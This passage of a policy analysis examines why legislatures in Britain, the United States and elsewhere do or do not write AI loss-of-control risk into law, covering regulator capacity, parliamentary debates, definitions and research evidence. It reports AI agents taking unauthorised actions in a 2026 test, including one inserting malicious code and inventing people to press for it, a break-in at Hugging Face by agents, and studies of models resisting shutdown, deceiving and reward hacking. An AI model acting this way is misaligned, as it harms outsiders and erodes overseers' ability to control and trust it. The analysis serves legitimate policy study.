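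The Center's findings may not reach legislators either. In June, Republican senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that the Center had been told to stop publishing its test results. He noted that President Trump's order earlier that month gave tasks to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency. If the reports were right, Congress would have learned less from the tests, however skilled the testers were.

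### Britain and the American states

The UK's AI Security Institute lists more than 100 technical staff on its website. Its interim director was the chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Its chief technology officer used to lead a governance team at OpenAI and also advises the prime minister on AI. Ministers would find it hard to say that nobody in government understood the risk, and the delay to a British bill isn't due to a shortage of people who could advise on one. Yet the Institute has no statutory mandate, as Schwab and colleagues point out.

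California's position is nearly the reverse. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) lists 1,914 positions and $3 billion for the Office of Emergency Services in 2026–27, of which $2.4 billion is for special programmes and grants. The office has nine divisions, including one for earthquake safety but none for AI. It does oversee the state's cybersecurity centre, which is probably the closest it comes to having the necessary skills. It has also struggled with a large technology project, a digital 911 system that it expected to finish by 2022 and now expects to finish in 2030. It has spent $456.6 million on the system since 2019.

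According to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53* (2025), the Office of Emergency Services might need a few million dollars a year to receive risk summaries, review incident reports and write an annual report. Those duties would not make it a testing institute. The Department of Technology, which advises on which models the law should cover, might need hundreds of thousands of dollars. The state already has plenty of lawyers, but not other kinds of experts. Its Department of Justice, which enforces the law and has more than 6,000 positions, would need at least a few hundred thousand dollars if it hired staff for the purpose.

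New York is creating an office inside its Department of Financial Services, which ordinarily supervises banks and insurers. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* says the office can make rules. Davis Polk, another law firm, adds that the office will administer the act and, alongside the attorney general, enforce some provisions against large developers. Illinois has chosen to rely partly on outside expertise through compulsory audits.

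| Body | Staff or money | Power over frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | None; companies choose what to submit |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | $11 million; $28 million requested for 2027 | None; companies take part by agreement |
| Canada's institute | Expansion promised in 2026 | None |
| EU AI Office | Testing capacity promised by 2027 | Supervises models on the market, with fines |
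| California Office of Emergency Services | 1,914 positions, mostly for other work | Receives reports; the attorney general enforces |
| New York's new office | To be set up under the RAISE Act | Makes rules and enforces part of the act |

Capacity is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a law that names loss of control. But the comparison slightly understates the importance of expertise, because California's legislators could also draw on outside knowledge from an expert report, several nearby universities, and developers willing to comment on drafts. A legislature in Nairobi or Lima has much less of this. Britain, however, has both the universities and the institute, and it still has no law that names loss of control.

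### Is disclosure what a weak regulator can manage?

A shortage of specialists may still influence which duties a legislature chooses. An office with few of them can collect safety frameworks and summarise incident reports. It would struggle more to enforce a shutdown duty, which requires checking that the switch works, or to use a halting power well, which requires judging, perhaps within hours, whether a model is dangerous enough to stop. On this account, US states require disclosure because it is what they can administer.

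*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53 with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the law in much this way. Companies "hold much of the relevant technical expertise", so they design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and public bodies then check what they say. The report adds that policymakers risk entrenching bad rules if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. Disclosure is meant to produce the evidence for better rules later. The report concludes that California must strengthen the system of outside evaluation on which the checking depends.

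Checking compliance is the weaker part at present. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from a group that wants stricter rules, argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. The state has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The state is hiring, though, and Michael Chen, one of the Carnegie report's writers, now works at the Office of Emergency Services. Another of the report's writers has gone to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI, which suggests that the state is competing with AI companies for such people.

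The history of SB 53 supports this account only in part. Two of the late amendments reduced the number of technical judgements the state had to make. The attorney general lost the power to adjust the law's scope, and some kinds of incident became reportable only if they caused harm. But the late amendments also dropped the independent auditors, and a state worried about its lack of expertise should have wanted to keep them, since they would have provided that expertise. Companies' preferences explain that deletion better. In its letter supporting the bill, Anthropic praised the use of "disclosure requirements rather than the prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

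The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency on grounds unrelated to staffing, calling it the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a sensible objection to prescribing particular tests, which may be obsolete within a year, but it is less persuasive against a shutdown duty, which can specify the result and leave the method to the developer.

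California's plans for 2027 suggest that a state can propose stronger powers before it has the staff to use them. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed one law to certify independent organisations that assess AI models for safety, and another to register AI auditors. The state has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for certifying the assessment organisations. Newsom recommended shutdown powers in November 2026. The plan depends on outside experts, as one would expect of a state with few of its own, but no assessment organisation could yet have been certified because the state was still writing the criteria.

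Legislators can also fund the missing expertise in the same law that requires it. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises California's legislature, describes a proposed ballot initiative that would set up a commission funded by fees on AI companies. The commission would review companies' plans for preventing harms that include loss of human control. It could certify independent evaluators, delay some expansions of a model's capabilities, and issue emergency orders. Governments likewise paid for expertise when they set up regulators for medicines and nuclear power.

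Regulators' weak capacity explains the American preference for disclosure fairly well, although companies also wanted disclosure. It explains much less well why some countries' laws never mention loss of control, because adding a risk to an existing list creates hardly any work for a regulator. In South Korea, adding loss of control would at most have given officials slightly longer assessments to read.

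## What legislators and experts say about the risk

Legislators in South Korea and elsewhere may have left loss of control out of their AI laws because they doubted the risk. They may have thought that people could never lose control of an AI system, that it wouldn't happen soon enough to need a law now, or that nobody could define it well enough to enforce a rule. A legislator who thought it impossible would oppose any clause on it, while one worried about definitions might accept a clause that left the details to a regulator.

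No study seems to have counted how often legislators express each doubt, but two debates in Britain's House of Lords in January 2026 allow a rough count. The first was about keeping advanced AI controllable (official record reproduced by Parallel Parliament, 2026), and the second was about an international moratorium on superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses people at every intellectual task. Twenty peers other than ministers spoke, two of them in both debates. None argued that AI could not escape human control. One doubted that current methods would lead to human-level AI, and another said that the timelines were long. Five of the ten who spoke in the second debate thought a moratorium unworkable, unwise or unachievable for now. The count is skewed because peers who don't take the subject seriously have little reason to attend.

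### Can it happen?

Scepticism in the British Parliament is mostly about superintelligence. Baroness Bennett, the Green peer who doubted current methods, said there was "a great deal of hype" about human-level AI. In an answer that month, the government treated both the definition and the feasibility of superintelligence as matters of debate (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for MPs, also described disagreement over whether superintelligence is possible and whether anyone could control it.

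People can lose control of a system that is far from superintelligent, and the EU Code's definition allows for this. The House of Lords Library notes that Britain's current and previous governments have both acknowledged the risk of loss of control. In a written answer, the minister Baroness Lloyd said that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously", and listed loss of control among the AI Security Institute's subjects (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). A month later, Lord Hunt quoted the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, on autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control" (Parallel Parliament, *superintelligent ai*, 2026).

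Some American politicians have expressed stronger doubts. In August 2024, Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to the sponsor of SB 1047 that the bill concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and neglected demonstrable ones such as misinformation and discrimination. "Hypothetical" here could mean either impossible or not yet observed. In September 2026, President Trump went further and dismissed warnings about AI safety as a hoax. By contrast, Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes Representative Ted Lieu as saying that powerful AI systems can "even resist human intervention". His Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, spoke of making sure people "keep the capability to control the technology we build".

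Elsewhere, some legislators who raised the dangers of advanced AI asked about security threats rather than loss of control. In April 2026, a Canadian senator asked the public safety minister about Anthropic's Mythos model as a potential national security threat, according to the Senate of Canada's *QUESTION PERIOD* (2026). The following month, Singaporean MPs asked about models that could steal data or disrupt critical infrastructure, in questions that the country's digital ministry published (MDDI, 2026). In *Senate Two-minute Statement*, Ciccone (2026) told Australia's Senate that AI was "rapidly transforming cyber risk". These single examples prove little about the three parliaments, and none of the speakers denied that people could lose control of AI. They were thinking of AI as a hacking tool that a person directs, and a legislator who sees it that way would ask for better cyber defences.

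### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge and left them to work on it with internet access. The Institute reported that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press for its acceptance. The Institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted but still calls the incident serious.

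After that summer, it was hard to argue that an AI agent would never act against its operators' wishes, but skeptics could still argue that the incidents were ordinary security failures. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blamed faulty test environments and said that years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented the incidents. Narayan (2026), the British AI minister, largely agreed. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament on 7 September, he said that existing controls and comprehensive monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". He added that testers had deliberately reduced some safeguards, and that some models had been told they were in a simulation and still believed this after they reached the real internet.

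A mistaken belief that it was in a simulation can't fully explain the model's behavior. When the Institute replayed its own scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. When asked separately, the model often described such an attack as harmful.

The argument that known controls would have stopped these agents is stronger, but it isn't a reason to oppose a law. If it is correct and experienced organisations hadn't applied those controls, a legislature could reasonably require them. Thallam, who rejects the idea that models outsmarted the people overseeing them, suggests that Congress could require companies to report incidents. Narayan also told Parliament that the affected organisations had all met their own jurisdictions' cybersecurity standards, so outsiders can't rely on their own defences if a developer's containment fails.

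### Is it near enough to legislate for?

Lord Ranger, a Conservative, told the Lords in February 2026 that most experts expected human-level AI between 2040 and 2045, "if at all" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He then turned to Britain's "global battle" for AI businesses. In the January debates, Lord Fairfax had suggested that superintelligence might arrive as early as 2030, and Baroness Cass had feared that fewer than five years were left to act. The minister, Lord Leong, said that some experts thought human-level AI was possible by 2030 and that the government was preparing for rapid progress.

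Ranger's dates resemble those in older surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, and their combined answers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Such forecasts go out of date quickly. Narayan told Parliament that the length of the cyber tasks frontier models could finish had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend.

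Even a distant risk can justify an early law. Baroness Harding, a Conservative, gave the example of Mary Warnock's committee on human fertilisation, which reported in 1984. It proposed banning experiments on embryos more than 14 days old, although scientists could then keep embryos alive for only a couple of days. The rule has lasted for forty years. But the committee could state its limit in days, and an inspector could check it. Nobody has proposed an equally simple limit for loss of control, so the case for an early law depends partly on whether the law can define the risk.

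### Can a law define it?

Viscount Camrose, speaking for the Conservative opposition, did not dispute the danger but said that regulation would "always lag behind capability" without an internationally accepted definition of human-level AI. Peers who were alarmed used "control" in different senses. Baroness Kidron was thinking of a state that depends on foreign software it cannot inspect or stop using, and Lord Hunt was thinking partly of military systems.

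*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) finds that neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's Code contains an "operationally complete definition" that could guide consistent oversight. Two inspectors could read the same text and disagree about whether an event counted as loss of control. The Institute's July incident is a useful test because its basic facts are public, and the last column of the table below applies each definition to it.

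| Source | Loss of control means | Did the July incident count? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | People lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Arguable: agents exceeded their instructions, but staff could stop them |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible | No |
| SB 53's incident list | Not defined; reportable if it causes death or bodily injury | Not reportable |
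| AI Kill Switch Act (US bill) | A model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend | Probably |
| Carlucci and colleagues | People can't reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt AI's changes to a developer's own systems in time to prevent serious harm | No: the targets were outsiders |

*AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) gives the wording of the Kill Switch Act. That wording sets the easiest of these tests to meet, and on its own it might cover many ordinary software faults. Under the bill, the federal cybersecurity agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers.

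Carlucci and colleagues also explain why it is hard to give regulators a number to enforce. To estimate the risk of a cyberattack, analysts break it into known steps and attach a probability to each. Loss of control has no accepted list of steps, no past catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, and only immature tests of a model's tendencies. The team instead applied methods from aviation and nuclear safety to a generic AI developer, which they reconstructed from companies' published safety frameworks and other public documents. These documents described monitoring and access controls fairly fully. They identified someone with authority to expand a model's deployment but nobody with authority to reduce, restrict or pause it. Companies may well have such a person internally, but a regulator working from published frameworks, as SB 53 largely intends, could not confirm that.

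The difficulty of defining loss of control is a good reason to write a narrow rule or let a regulator fill in the details, but not to leave the risk out of the law. California passed a law that names loss of control without defining it, and some provisions don't need a definition. For example, a shutdown duty requires a developer to be able to stop its model for any reason, so drafters have to define "shut down" but not "loss of control".

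### What the experiments support

Researchers agree more about what they have observed than about how to interpret it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control, in the strong sense they use the term, but were improving in relevant areas. They call policymakers' choice between acting early and waiting for conclusive data an "evidence dilemma."

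*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), published that October, is the most systematic review of the experiments. It examined 19 studies of eight properties that could help a model seek power and escape control. Three authors independently scored each study on whether it measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. The majority decided each score. A study with any score of "insufficient" could support only a rating of "speculative". Mostly cautious scores led to "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on the direction of the findings.

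| Property | Ratings for and against | Overall judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Agency (carrying out complex tasks alone) | 3 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible |
| Copying itself without help | 1 for, 1 against | Speculative |
| Learning a different goal from the intended one | 1 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how its work is scored) | 2 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible |
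| Self-preservation | 2 for, 0 against | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowledge of itself and its circumstances) | 3 for, 3 against | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | 6 for, 1 against | Weakly plausible |

The paper uses "weakly plausible" for evidence that points towards a property but has serious limitations. The term does not mean "unlikely", and the paper gives no probabilities. One study of self-preservation, for example, put 16 models in scenarios where they faced shutdown, and models acted to prevent it. But harmful action was the only way for the model to achieve its goal in those scenarios, so it may have been solving the problem it was given, with no interest in its own survival.

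Some features of the review make the evidence look weaker than it now is. It covers models available up to mid-2025, a generation behind those in the summer's incidents. Its poor rating for situational awareness also seems to conflict with a finding by Bengio and colleagues that models more often distinguish tests from real use. Both could be right, because a model might recognise a test without understanding much about itself. Uuk and colleagues also acknowledge that a more generous scorer could have reversed this rating. Other features of the review make the evidence look stronger. Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results, and the first two authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI.

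Legislators may never get better evidence of the risk. A legislature that insists on proof that a model can copy itself across the internet is asking for an experiment that nobody could responsibly run. The summer's incidents supplied some of the missing evidence from outside the laboratory, but the agents were pursuing tasks that people had set them. The incidents are therefore better evidence that models will use forbidden means than that they will seek power.

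Legislators also cite surveys of experts, though not always accurately. In the moratorium debate, Lord Strasburger said that a majority of AI researchers in a 2022 survey saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In the larger 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, between 38 and 51 percent did, depending on the wording of the question. Only the top of that range is a majority, though even 38 percent is a large share.

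### Does belief lead to law?

Accepting the risk has not been enough to produce a law in Britain. Its governments acknowledged the risk for years and promised binding rules, and then one of the most prominent incidents happened inside a government institute. In his September statement, Narayan mentioned that incident and those at OpenAI and Anthropic, and warned of "a significant risk to public safety and national security" if AI advanced faster than the means of controlling it. He announced cybersecurity guidance and £115 million for two programmes, one on biosecurity and one on responding to incidents involving AI agents, but no law on frontier models. The government did later propose powers over AI security incidents in its cybersecurity bill.

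The day after his statement, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development and use of superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then asked the prime minister to support it, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The government said the bill was not the right approach. Despite its timing, the bill probably resulted more from a longer campaign than from the incidents, because the campaign group ControlAI already had the backing of more than 100 parliamentarians in January.

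In the United States, Lieu and Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act on 23 July, before the Institute reported its incident, so that incident can't have prompted it. Lieu cited the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, which also dominated a Senate hearing in late September. The law professor Paul Ohm told senators that reports of the hack would "read like a criminal indictment" if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

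Much of the discussion around that hearing was about liability under existing law. The main federal hacking statute requires prosecutors to prove that somebody knew the access was unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to break in. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson he would not bring such a charge. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer, replied that a company could plead ignorance only the first time. This debate could lead to a law that punishes companies after a break-in but contains no rules for preventing loss of control.

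The incidents also influenced proposals in Australia and California, and increased both the number of bills and the powers they contained. Australian ministers promised reporting rules after a model reached non-public government files, and one sponsor of the new California bills said the state must ensure "that humans remain in control of AI", according to Common Dreams' *California Moves to Rein In Runaway AI Development 'While There's Still Time'* (2026). None of these proposals was law by early December 2026. The only enacted American provisions on loss of control came from quieter debates, in laws that the governors of California, New York and Illinois signed before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July.

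Believing in the risk can lead legislators to oppose regulation. Lord Markham, a Conservative, accepted that serious people put the risk at around 10 percent. He opposed a one-sided moratorium because he expected a "winner-takes-all world" and was more afraid of North Korea or al-Qaeda building superintelligence first. But he supported research into kill switches, which he wanted Britain to share with everyone. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible while President Trump was in office.

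Ministers' objections were also about method. Leong said that the government preferred to regulate most AI where people use it. When Lord Clement-Jones asked whether this gave "a free pass to general AI developers", Leong answered that the government was still working out whether to regulate infrastructure, data or models. This is consistent with doubt about the risk not being the main obstacle in Britain, because opponents of legislation accept the danger but disagree about how to address it. Trump's remark and Lofgren's letter give more support to doubt as an explanation in the United States, although most of the congressional proposals that went furthest came from people who plainly believed in the risk.

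### Officials and voters

Surveys of legislators could be better evidence than speeches, but the best-known one is old and covered AI broadly. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a survey of local policymakers conducted in 2022 and again in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. The officials expected more surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation. A majority supported government oversight of AI, and Republican support rose to a majority between the two waves. Many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Local officials don't write laws on frontier models, and attitudes may have changed in the three years since the survey.

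Polls suggest that most American adults want AI safety rules, so voters' indifference doesn't explain the missing provisions well either. In a 2025 Gallup survey of about 3,100 American adults, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. In a poll of 2,000 adults that year by the Future of Life Institute, which is not neutral on the issue, 64 percent said superhuman AI should never be developed or should not be developed until it was proved safe and controllable. But people can hold such views without voting on them, so a legislator who ignored loss of control in 2025 probably had little to fear at the next election.

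### Why speeches are weak evidence of motive

Several of the peers who gave the strongest warnings had help from ControlAI. Lord Fairfax thanked it for support in preparing his speech, Baroness Ritchie mentioned its briefings, and Lord Hunt and Baroness Foster also thanked it. Two peers quoted the same remark by Anthropic's chief executive, that people understand perhaps 3 percent of how AI systems work. Speakers can be both sincere and well briefed, but twenty speeches that draw on shared material are weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgements.

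People's positions also affect what they are willing to say. A former British defence secretary compared the threat of superintelligence to nuclear war in a commentary for RUSI, a defence research institute, while retiring from the House of Lords. Someone leaving Parliament has no ministerial career to protect. Ministers speak from agreed texts. In the moratorium debate Baroness Lloyd said she was "unable to speculate on any further legislation", and this would have been the correct answer whether the government was drafting a bill or had abandoned one.

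Opponents with several objections to a bill may voice the most respectable one. Lofgren and the other California Democrats who attacked the evidence behind SB 1047 included representatives of Silicon Valley, where companies the bill would have regulated employ many people. They may have doubted the science, worried about local jobs, or both, and a letter about immature science would read the same in each case. In a few sentences, Lord Ranger gave a distant date for human-level AI and made an appeal on behalf of British start-ups, and it is impossible to tell which mattered more to him.

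The legislators whose views would be most useful have mostly not commented on loss of control. A Korean or Chilean legislator who privately thought the risk was far-fetched would have had no reason to say so unless someone had proposed a clause about it.
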